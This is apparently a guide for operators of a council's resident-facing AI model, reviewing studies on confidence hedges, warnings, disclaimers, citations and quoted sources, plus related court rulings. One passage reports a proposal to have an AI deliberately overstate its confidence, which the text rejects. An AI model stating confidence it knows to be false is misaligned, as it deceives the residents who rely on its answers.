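| Impersonal hedge at random (Kim and colleagues) | 95% → 83% | 67% → 52% |
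| Score for the whole answer (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 83% → 77% | 52% → 55% |
| Score for each argument (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 83% → 82% | 52% → 52% |
| Shading on words (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 83% → 89% | 52% → 57% |
| Description, plus a hedge on wrong moves only (Poelitz and colleagues) | Little change, 74% with the display | 78% → 36% |

Shading made people accept more answers of both kinds, the opposite of what an operator wants from a warning. This is possibly because most words in an answer have little or no shading, so the answer looks mostly sound. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what to check, while others called it "visual noise". The other two displays did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI.

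The scores for each argument instead reduced checking. People opened links for an estimated 32% of answers, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere. Their searches were better directed, covering 34% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones. Even so, no display significantly changed the share of questions people got right, which ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups.

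The displays differed in detail, in appearance and in how the researchers obtained the scores, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered. Kim and colleagues do, however, consider the results of other experiments on highlighting promising, particularly when the estimates are well calibrated. They cite work by Spatharioti and colleagues on AI search and by Vasconcelos and colleagues on computer code. *PaperTrail* (2026), which describes a tool for answering questions about research papers, cites a lab study in which highlighting helped users catch errors, but also a comparison in which word-level cues reduced overreliance without reliably improving appropriate reliance. An operator should therefore test highlighting on its own users before adopting it.

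### Longer answers seem more reliable

An assistant's answers can also convey unintended confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people in the US judged answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini. Each person saw 40 questions with the model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

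People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. They also separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own token probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about accuracy that the explanations did not convey.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and had the models say they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words. People trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word version, a difference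 that could easily be due to chance.

A long answer can therefore weaken the effect of a hedge. If the council's assistant tells the resident it isn't sure about the deadline and then adds three paragraphs on how appeals work, the extra text may restore some of the trust that the hedge removed. The council could ask for short answers, but the system prompt should also tell the model to keep its hedges, which it might otherwise drop to save space.

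More usefully, each step in the wording from "sure" to "not sure" lowered people's confidence in the answer. Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and separated right answers from wrong ones better, than with the usual explanations. This was a simulation from existing ratings, so nobody in the experiment used an assistant whose wording always matched its confidence.

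In the multiple-choice part, participants also had to choose an answer themselves. Wording that matched the model's confidence helped them judge the AI's answers but did not make their own more accurate. Most did not know the subject well enough to improve on the AI. Across these experiments, when participants rejected the AI's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of the same questions.

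*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a similar result for numerical confidence scores. The scores made people's trust more accurate but did not improve their decisions, because people could not tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores. A council resident who learns that the deadline is doubtful has much the same problem, since she can't work out the right one herself. The assistant needs to pair the hedge with something she can do, such as phoning the benefits office.

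### The objection that users ignore the signal

Most of the evidence suggests that people pay attention to stated confidence even when they shouldn't. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its stated confidence averaged 60% in the first, 70% in the second and 80% in the third. Participants adopted its advice 40%, 57% and 70% of the time, respectively.

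Villavicencio and colleagues found some support for the objection. In their study, a single score for the whole answer had no significant effect on agreement or checking. The score slightly lowered participants' confidence in their own answers, from 4.25 to 4.09 on a five-point scale, so they had noticed it. Some participants did not understand where the scores came from, and others noticed that the scores did not always match the quality of the answers.

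Poelitz and colleagues cite a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of AI advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the AI's stated confidence. So residents who have seen the council's assistant make several confident mistakes may well stop believing its confidence figures.

People in these experiments also saw the signal only briefly, usually in a single session, so the results can't show whether a resident still notices a hedge on her twentieth visit. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that a hedge competes with many other cues in real conversations. Records of those conversations rarely show what a user believed or decided afterwards.

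### The objection that a bad signal is worse than none

A wrong confidence label can mislead people who follow it. Fregosi and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence. They scripted the advice to be right on ten puzzles. The label fitted the advice on eight puzzles, with high confidence for right advice or low confidence for wrong advice. On seven puzzles, right advice was labelled low or wrong advice was labelled high, and on the other five the label was "medium".

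People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points from their first answer to their final one when the confidence labels matched the accuracy of the advice, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. People more often gave up a right answer for wrong advice when that advice had a high-confidence label. When right advice had a low-confidence label, they rejected it more often than they switched to it.

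The researchers call these two sets of puzzles "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but the sets differ more than those terms suggest. In the first set, the label perfectly separated right advice from wrong, which no real assistant can do. The two sets also contained different puzzles in a fixed order, so some of the 18-point gap may come from differences between the puzzles.

Li and colleagues tested a milder and more realistic fault, in which average confidence was only 10 points too high or too low. Participants' accuracy rose by 11.9 points from first to final answers in the well-calibrated group, by 7.2 in the overconfident group and by 6.5 in the underconfident group. Overconfidence led people to follow more wrong advice, and underconfidence led them to reject more correct advice. Only 26% of the overconfident group and 29% of the underconfident group correctly identified the problem.

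The researchers then repeated the experiment with 126 people, telling them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated and giving them feedback on ten practice photos. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the fault, but their accuracy gains hardly changed, at 8.0 points with the overconfident AI and 7.0 with the underconfident one. People with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often. Telling residents that the assistant tends to overstate its confidence is therefore unlikely to make an inaccurate confidence figure useful.

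Neither experiment included a group that got advice without any confidence signal. They show that a good signal is better than a bad one, but can't show whether a bad signal is worse than none. Three experiments with such a comparison give a mixed answer:

- The random hedges in the experiment by Kim and colleagues improved accuracy, at least in the first-person form, but with an assistant that was wrong half the time.
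- The uncalibrated scores in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues did not significantly change accuracy, but two of the three displays made people agree with the AI more or check less.
- The poorly targeted hedges in the experiment by Poelitz and colleagues did not improve decisions. The researchers conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good, although the drop in acceptance of right moves was not statistically significant.

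The objection is therefore plausible but unproven. The risk is probably greatest when a poor confidence signal looks precise or discourages people from checking, and when the assistant is accurate enough that a false warning does more harm than good.

Some researchers have argued for deliberately miscalibrating the confidence an AI states, but this would be a poor choice for a council. Fregosi and colleagues discuss a study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which overstating an AI's confidence sometimes improved people's accuracy, because people do not interpret probabilities perfectly. If a council did this, residents would see a figure that the council knew to be false, and wrong advice about a benefit claim would look more certain than it was.

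### What to display

Once the corrected estimates have passed the tests for calibration and discrimination, the council can have the assistant hedge its less certain answers and state the rest plainly. For parking questions, the assistant withholds answers with confidence below 75%, so the council might hedge those from 75% to 90%: "I'm not sure, but I think your permit covers both streets. The parking office can confirm this." For benefit deadlines, the assistant already withholds answers below 90%, so showing confidence would add little.

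The council's software should set the wording by applying a fixed rule to the corrected estimate, rather than have the model generate it. Percentages are more suitable for staff who see many answers and can learn what the figures mean than for residents who visit once a year. Percentages also suggest more precision than a few hundred marked answers can support. Answers without a hedge should not open with "I'm certain", because Kim and colleagues warn that first-person statements of confidence may increase overreliance.

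If the confidence figures are poorly calibrated but higher figures still go with more accurate answers, the council can correct the figures and display the result. If they don't, it should display none of them and rely on its fixed rules by subject. Otherwise residents would rely on figures that are almost uninformative, and a warning about their quality would probably not help.

Most operators start without knowing whether the model's confidence figures are calibrated, and they should keep those figures from users until staff have marked a sample of answers. In the meantime, the council shouldn't tell the model to stop hedging, because that could hide real doubt, but it should check whether hedged answers are wrong more often than the others. If 30% of hedged answers are wrong compared with 10% of the others, the hedges are worth keeping. If both rates are about 15%, the hedges only make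 residents warier of the assistant's answers in general.

The assistant can state specific facts about its sources in any of these cases, because those facts don't depend on a confidence estimate. If it tells the resident, "The council last reviewed this page in March 2024," she can judge for herself whether that is reason enough to check the answer.

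## Decide whether to show a general warning

A general warning that the assistant can make mistakes takes the council only minutes to add and needs no confidence estimates. But it is the same for every answer, whereas a review date gives the resident information about the page behind a particular answer. In most trials, general warnings made little or no measurable difference to what people did, although some of those trials were too small to detect a modest effect.

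### What assistants show now

ChatGPT's standard notice reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Several researchers have copied this wording into their experiments, so more is known about it than about most alternatives.

LG München I (2026), a judgment by a regional court in Munich, describes how Google labels the German version of its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Google states in a heading that the overview was made "mit KI" (with AI) and provides further explanations in a box that opens from a three-dot menu. The heading doesn't mention errors, and few people in a hurry are likely to open the menu.

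An operator should check its notice on both phones and computers after each update, because a label can disappear from one but not the other. In *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews*, Schwartz (2026) reported in October that some results on desktop computers had lost the label, while the mobile version still had it.

Models sometimes write warnings into their answers too, but in medicine this has become rare. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models and looked for explicit disclaimers, such as a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the model released in 2022 to 12.4% for those released in 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025.

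The 2022 figure is less reliable than the trend because it comes from only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on medication safety. Sharma and colleagues also didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so some answers without a disclaimer may still have given that advice. For medical images, they report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 1.05% figure is hard to reconcile with their own results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model that added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image.

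Nobody outside the companies knows why the disclaimers disappeared. Sharma and colleagues found that models that interpreted images more accurately tended to add fewer disclaimers. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher quoted in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, suggests a commercial motive, since people who worry less about errors will use a product more.

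Sharma and colleagues tested the models in early 2025 through the developers' programming interfaces, as an operator's software would. Newer models may behave differently. Still, a council that wants residents to see a warning should put it on the page rather than rely on the model to write one.

### Trials that found no effect

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Students chose between two diagnoses for each of three cases. They then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. One randomly chosen group saw the notice prominently displayed with the feedback, and the other group didn't. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the warning and 15.9% with it.

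The paper's title is more definite than its data justify. The researchers estimated an odds ratio of 1.09, where 1 would mean that the warning had no effect, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 2.59. From a baseline of 15.3% of diagnoses changed, that interval corresponds to roughly 8% to 32%. The result is therefore compatible with the warning either halving or doubling the number of changes.

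The students also took little of ChatGPT's advice. On a scale from 0 (ignoring advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), they averaged 0.15, half the average in an earlier analysis of many advice experiments. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a warning could hardly reduce it further. A resident who asks the council's own assistant about council rules may well start with much more trust.

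The trial also cannot show whether a warning helps people reject wrong advice. The researchers designed every case to be ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, so a student who switched had not clearly made a mistake. The warning may have made some students think harder. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance.

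A larger experiment in Germany measured trust instead of decisions. In October 2023, researchers asked 508 adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen with nanoparticles, and showed them a chat about it with a fictional assistant. One group first read a notice that the assistant's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The notice did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the assistant or how credible they found its information. It made the assistant seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

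Many participants may have overlooked the notice. About 55% failed a check on whether they remembered any information about the assistant's data sources, but excluding these participants did not change the results much. Participants' trust was far more closely related to their general attitude to chatbots than to the notice.

Everything the fictional assistant said about sunscreen was correct, so lower trust would have been a drawback, and the result is partly reassuring. But it doesn't show how people would have reacted to a wrong answer with the same notice.

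Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, did use misleading content. In their first experiment, they divided 603 people in the US into six groups of about 100. Most groups read a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. One group then saw ChatGPT's standard notice. Afterwards, participants rated how much they agreed with statements based on the article's argument and how much they trusted AI-generated information.

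The notice did not significantly change ratings of agreement with the article's argument or of general trust in AI. The researchers calculated that the agreement data were nearly six times as likely if the notice had no effect as if it had one. For trust, the ratio was only about 1.6, which is too weak to establish whether the notice had an effect.

Another group read the article after a 174-word warning that explained how AI can reproduce biases and invent facts. They trusted AI-generated information less than people who read the article without the warning, but it influenced them about as much. Spearing and colleagues suspect that these readers had become more skeptical but knew too little about economics to find the flaws in the argument.

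In a second experiment with 620 people, a 77-word correction shown after a similar article did reduce the article's influence. The correction said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. When people read both the correction and a general passage about AI's weaknesses, the article no longer had a detectable influence. The council can only correct errors it knows about. If staff discover that the assistant has been giving out a 60-day deadline, they should publish a correction that names the error and gives the right deadline. A reminder that AI makes mistakes would probably do little for people who have already read the wrong deadline.

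### A disclaimer compared with two alternatives

None of these trials measured separately how people treated right and wrong answers. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) did so in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, with 400 people in the US. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After each first answer, the participant saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that it was right on about half of the logic questions.

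One group saw the advice unchanged. A second group saw it with a disclaimer at the end that began "Remember to verify this information" and added that the assistant might not know the full context. A third group saw red and pink highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The fourth received an "implicit answer", which argued for one option without naming it or left out the last step of the calculation, so people had to work out the advice themselves.

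The first two columns of figures below show what people did on the logic questions when their first answer differed from the AI's. The last two are rough estimates of how often people would correctly follow or reject the advice if they reacted the same way to a more accurate assistant.

| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right choices if the AI is right 50% of the time | Right choices if the AI is right 80% of the time |
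|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 44% | 55% | 62% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 64% | 68% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 62% | 57% | 54% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

Highlighting and implicit answers made people reject significantly more wrong advice. People in these groups also followed less of the right advice, although that drop was not statistically significant. The trade-off looks worthwhile with an AI that is right half the time, but with one that is right 80% of the time, both versions do worse than unchanged advice. In Villavicencio and colleagues' medical experiment, highlighting instead made people accept more of both right and wrong answers.

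Only the disclaimer appeared to make participants follow helpful advice more often and unhelpful advice less often. The rate of following helpful advice divided by the rate of following unhelpful advice rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). But the researchers compared this ratio between an intervention and the unchanged advice 12 times across the two tasks, without correcting for the number of comparisons. This was the only significant improvement, so it could easily be due to chance.

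The jar experiment provides little support for a general warning. People who saw the disclaimer moved less towards the AI's estimate overall. The share who almost completely adopted an unhelpful estimate fell significantly, from 32% to 21%. The share who did so with a helpful estimate fell from 47% to 39%, which was not significant. The ratio of the two shares did not improve significantly either, so the disclaimer seems to have increased general caution more than it improved judgment.

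The disclaimer did not significantly improve final accuracy on either task. Across all groups, participants got 36.0% of the logic questions right alone and 46.1% after the advice. They could have reached 62.1% by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's. Participants also committed to an answer before they saw any advice, which probably made them more careful than a resident who types a question and reads the reply.

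### Intending to check and checking

The most encouraging result for reminders comes from Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*. In 2025, they showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of two chats, one about a travel or service decision and the other about sleep and tiredness. Under each answer, half of the participants also saw a row of source labels and a short panel. The panel contained a warning that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for the individual, and advice to check authoritative sources and consult a professional where appropriate.

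People who saw the additions reported a stronger intention to check, averaging 4.72 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.41. Intention to rely on the answer hardly differed, at 4.97 and 5.03 respectively. A resident could likewise intend both to check the deadline and to act on it.

Yu and colleagues also recorded whether participants opened a small panel of source information, which was available after each set of questions. Of those who had seen the additions, 42% opened it at least once, compared with 27% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds ratio was 1.76, with an interval from 0.95 to 3.27. The true effect could be large, but the data do not rule out no effect.

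Opening that panel is also a very easy form of checking, since nobody had to find another website or phone anyone. The researchers themselves treat it as a sign of curiosity about sources. The additions had already shown people a row marked "source" and told them they could expand it, so some may have opened the later panel because they recognised it.

The trial tested the source labels and the reminder together, so it can't show which of them mattered. The labels were generic, such as "authoritative source A", and didn't refer to real documents. An operator should not copy them, since they would suggest evidence that doesn't exist. The answers also contained no errors, so the trial could not measure whether anyone would catch one.

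### Wording, placement and timing

No trial described here compared several wordings of a general warning while keeping everything else the same. Comparisons between trials are only suggestive, because their tasks and participants also differed.

| Trial | What the warning told people | When they saw it | Sign of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kıyak and colleagues | ChatGPT can make mistakes, check important information | With the advice | None on diagnoses |
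| German sunscreen experiment | The data sources are unknown and may be poor | Before the chat | None that the researchers considered large enough to matter |
| Spearing and colleagues | ChatGPT can make mistakes, check important information | After the article | None |
| Bo and colleagues | Verify this and adapt it to your own problem | At the end of each piece of advice | Less reliance on wrong advice in some analyses |
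| Yu and colleagues | The answer may not suit you, check authoritative sources or ask a professional | Under each answer, with source labels | Stronger intention to check |

The two warnings that showed some sign of an effect appeared with every answer and gave people a reason to check based on their own circumstances. ChatGPT's notice also tells people to check, but doesn't explain why their own case might be different. Copying the more specific wording is reasonable because it takes no more effort, but the table can't show that the wording was responsible for any effect.

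*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) compared disclaimer placements in a small study. Each of the 52 participants read about ten short texts on finance, health or AI and rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.12 for texts with no disclaimer, 3.23 for small print at the end, 3.40 for bold text at the end and 3.26 for a banner at the top. The differences were not statistically significant.

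People who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence 3.12 on average, so the question can't have measured a disclaimer's effect very well. The study is therefore weak evidence for both the claim that placement makes no difference and the idea of putting the warning in bold at the end.

Some participants in Todkar's study wrote that they took the disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest or aware of its limits, and one reported more confidence in the information as a result. The paper does not report how many people reacted this way, and most of the sample was highly educated. But the comments show how a warning could backfire. A resident might think that an assistant that admits it can make mistakes has probably taken care to get her deadline right.

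### Habituation

People may stop noticing a warning that appears every time, especially when most of the answers are right. Researchers call this habituation or alarm fatigue. None of these trials measured it, because each took place in one session with only a few texts or questions. Bo and colleagues expect static disclaimers to work best for new users and in short or occasional interactions, and acknowledge that any benefit may fade with regular use.

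Todkar interprets one result as evidence of habituation. For texts about AI, average influence was 3.11 with the top banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer. A difference of 0.01 on a five-point scale could have many explanations, and the study did not follow participants over time.

A resident who visits the council's website once a year is unlikely to get used to its warning. But if she uses ChatGPT every day and has learned to ignore a very similar warning there, she may ignore the council's on her first visit. This is speculation, because none of these trials tested whether habituation carries over from one assistant to another.

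Bo and colleagues suggest keeping a warning effective for longer by varying how it appears in the conversation or by showing it only where errors are especially likely. They cite a classroom study in which disclaimers reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance. The council could follow the second suggestion with a fixed rule by subject, showing its warning for benefits and debt but not for bin collection days. Prompts tied to a particular claim are more specific and belong with the sources and links that help a resident check it.

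### What a warning does for legal responsibility

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* suggests that operators should not count on a warning to protect them when an answer is wrong. The tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's mistake even though the passenger could have found the correct information elsewhere on its website.

If the resident misses her appeal deadline because the assistant told her she had 60 days, the council might argue that it had told her in its notice to check. That argument is a little stronger than Air Canada's, because the instruction would have been explicit. But she would still suffer the consequences of an error that the council made on its own website about its own rules. Blanchard and colleagues' account of the case doesn't mention a warning, so the tribunal may not have considered this defence. A Canadian tribunal's ruling also doesn't bind courts in other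 countries.

In a similar German case, the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) held Google directly liable in May 2026 for false statements in an AI Overview that linked a publishing company to scams and subscription traps. Although the overview had an AI heading, the court treated the text as Google's own content and denied Google the legal protection that search engines usually have for other people's content. It prohibited Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The trade magazine Security Management reported that Google planned to appeal.

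SKW Schwarz's law firm newsletter *KI Flash* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The overview was a continuous text in the AI's own words, contained claims that were not in its sources and gave readers advice, such as cancelling their subscriptions. An average user would take it for Google's answer to the question. Four days later, a Berlin court decided differently in a trademark case about cheap imitations of branded perfumes. The AI text in that case stayed close to the ordinary search results and linked each statement to one of them, and the court did not consider it Google's own commercial use of the brands.

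The Munich case concerned a company that the AI had described falsely, so it doesn't settle what the council would owe the resident who relied on a wrong answer. But a council's assistant normally has the features that counted against Google. It writes in its own words, advises people what to do and appears under the council's name. An AI label is unlikely to make its answers look as if they came from someone other than the council.

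Users can also be responsible when checking is part of their job. Courts in several jurisdictions have penalised lawyers for filing documents with citations that AI had invented, treating the mistake as the lawyers' failure to verify. A council employee who passes on an unchecked answer from an internal assistant may be in a similar position, but a resident has no professional duty to check.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires operators and developers to disclose the use of AI in certain cases, including when people deal directly with an AI system. A warning that "answers may contain mistakes" may not meet that duty if it never mentions AI. An operator should therefore write the warning and the AI disclosure as separate messages, even if they appear side by side, and have a lawyer check which rules apply to the service.

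### Whether to keep the warning

The council should probably show a general warning anyway. The warning is true, takes almost no effort to add, and may help a resident who has never used an AI assistant and doesn't know that a fluent answer can be wrong. The trials are too limited to exclude a small benefit like this. The notice can also give the benefit office's phone number, which is useful to a resident who doubts an answer, whether or not the notice prompted the doubt.

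The measured drawbacks are also small. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, the additions lowered the assistant's perceived trustworthiness from 5.39 to 5.20 on a seven-point scale and did not make the screen harder to use. Bo and colleagues found that people considered advice with a disclaimer somewhat less helpful but needed little extra time to read it.

A bigger risk is that the council treats the warning as a safeguard and becomes less careful about everything else. When the council decides whether the assistant is accurate enough to answer questions about benefits, it should assume that no resident will read the warning. If the error rate is unacceptable on that assumption, the council should withhold those answers or send the questions to staff.

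The council could use a notice like this: "You are talking to an AI assistant. It can get council rules wrong and may not know your circumstances. Before you act on a deadline or an amount, check your decision letter or call the benefits office." The council should put the notice where residents can see it while they read an answer, on phones as well as computers, and not in a menu. The decision letter is a particularly good source to check because it concerns the resident's own claim and she already has it at home.

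## Make individual answers easier to check

A notice that tells the resident to check important information leaves her to decide which part of the answer matters, find a page that covers it and compare the two. The council can do some of this for her, for example by quoting the rule under the answer. It can also require her to think before she sees or accepts an answer.

The effort a check takes seems to matter a great deal. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting users from manipulative chatbots, cites five experiments with 731 people by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations of an AI's advice reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the task alone. The resident can't work out an appeal deadline by thinking about it, so she will either look it up or take the assistant's word for it.

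### Links and explanations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on links. It gave 308 people in the US eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant was right on four questions and wrong on four. Its answer appeared alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search elsewhere.

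The last column is a rough estimate of how often people would choose correctly if they reacted the same way to an assistant that was right 80% of the time.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct choices if the AI is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 58% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 66% |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 65% |
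| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 69% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Links alone protected people best from wrong answers, but by the same rough calculation, adding an explanation gives better results overall once the assistant is right more than about 57% of the time. The council should therefore keep a short explanation and include links with it.

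The links in this experiment were unusually good, because all were real and relevant and most led to accurate pages. Opening one would therefore often expose a wrong answer. But if the council's assistant takes a 60-day limit from an expired page, the resident who opens the link will find the same mistake there. The questions were also unusual, because the researchers had picked ones that most people got wrong in a pilot. This probably explains why people given only an answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones.

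Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a link still chose correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't open them and 20% when there were no links. Some of that difference may be because careful people open more links. When answers had no explanation, links added about 11 seconds to a question if the assistant was right and about 30 seconds if it was wrong.

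Explanations sometimes revealed that an answer was wrong. One wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction like this and 83% of the time when the explanation was consistent. Only three explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not added them deliberately, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

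In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit from explanations on logic questions from the law school admission test. The AI was right on six of ten questions. People who saw ChatGPT-5's explanation accepted 89% of its right answers and corrected 48% of its wrong ones, compared with 63% and 28% for people who saw only the answer. On visual puzzles, people who read an explanation corrected 16% of the errors, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Each group had only 20 people.

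A likely reason for the contrast is that a reader can check each step of a logical argument against the question, but can't do that with a population figure. If the council's assistant tells a resident that her letter is dated 3 March and the month therefore ends on 3 April, she can check both the date and the calculation, whereas an explanation that the regulations allow one month gives her nothing to check.

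### Citations that don't support the answer

Links also make an answer look more reliable. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding reference links raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and invalid links, including broken or invented ones, had the same effect as valid ones. Participants only rated the answers, so the study doesn't show whether they would have acted on them.

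People notice some bad citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a ChatGPT-based website ten questions of their own. The answers had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the citations with ones drawn at random from other people's questions. People trusted cited answers more than uncited ones, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. When people had looked at a random citation, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citation.

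But participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%), and a check just meant holding the mouse over a number to see the web address. The other answers still benefited from having citations, even though participants hadn't checked them.

These results are compatible with the benefit that Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found, because the links in their study mostly led to pages with the right information. The council should extend its check of claims against the retrieved text to the citations. It should remove any link to a page that doesn't support the sentence beside it, because that link would lend the council's authority to an unsupported claim.

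### Quote the passage beside the answer

People look at evidence far more often when they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. Participants could click once to open two short documents in closed boxes beside each verdict. Most (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

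The researchers also varied the explanation. One group read why the AI reached its verdict, another read why it was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage. In the third group, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% and 55% in the other two. Yet all three groups accepted wrong verdicts at similar rates, from 32% to 39%. Overall, people accepted about 73% of right verdicts. People named the documents as a basis for 68% of their decisions and the AI's explanation for 52%.

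Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. It also can't show that the boxes alone explain the high rate of opening. Participants were there only to judge claims, whereas a resident has come to lodge an appeal. Warren and colleagues also hid where the documents came from, and some participants took statistics as a sign of a respectable source.

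People who open a source may still miss that it contradicts the answer. In a pilot reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people each judged one recommendation with a factual error that contradicted its supporting source. Only one identified the error. Six identified a different kind of mistake, a recommendation that broke a requirement in the instructions they had just read.

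The council can shorten the comparison by quoting the sentence that settles the question directly under the answer. Its software should copy that sentence from the document, because a model that retypes it may drop a word such as "normally". The quotation should still have a link to the full page beside it, since an exception may follow the quoted sentence.

### Who checks, and how

Some people check almost every answer, while others check almost none. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three of them correctly. Participants could click a button to open a web search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. On ordinary websites, 82 people checked all six questions and 63 checked none.

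People were not significantly more or less likely to check the chatbot's answer when it was wrong. Those who reported more trust in chatbots were less likely to consult other AI tools or ordinary websites. People consulted ordinary websites more often when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. That belief helped them reject wrong answers, but it also led them to reject right ones.

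Those who consulted further AI sources, such as a second chatbot or a search engine's AI summary, gave more correct answers. Visits to ordinary websites had no such association with accuracy. It would be a mistake to conclude that the council should send residents to a second chatbot, for several reasons:

- People chose their own sources. Those who opened a second AI tool may simply have been more skilled or more motivated.
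- The association held between people but not within them. A participant was no more accurate on questions where he or she consulted more AI sources than usual. People may also seek extra help on the hardest questions, which would hide a real benefit.
- Further AI sources went with better results when the chatbot was right, but not significantly when it was wrong. They may mostly have reassured people about right answers.
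- The researchers wrote most of the questions to exploit conflicting web pages and drew the wrong options from misleading search results. Web search would probably do better on a council's appeal rules.

The finding about trust has a similar weakness. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so checking the chatbot's answers and catching its errors may have lowered people's trust in it. Many people also left the study when they learned about the browser extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

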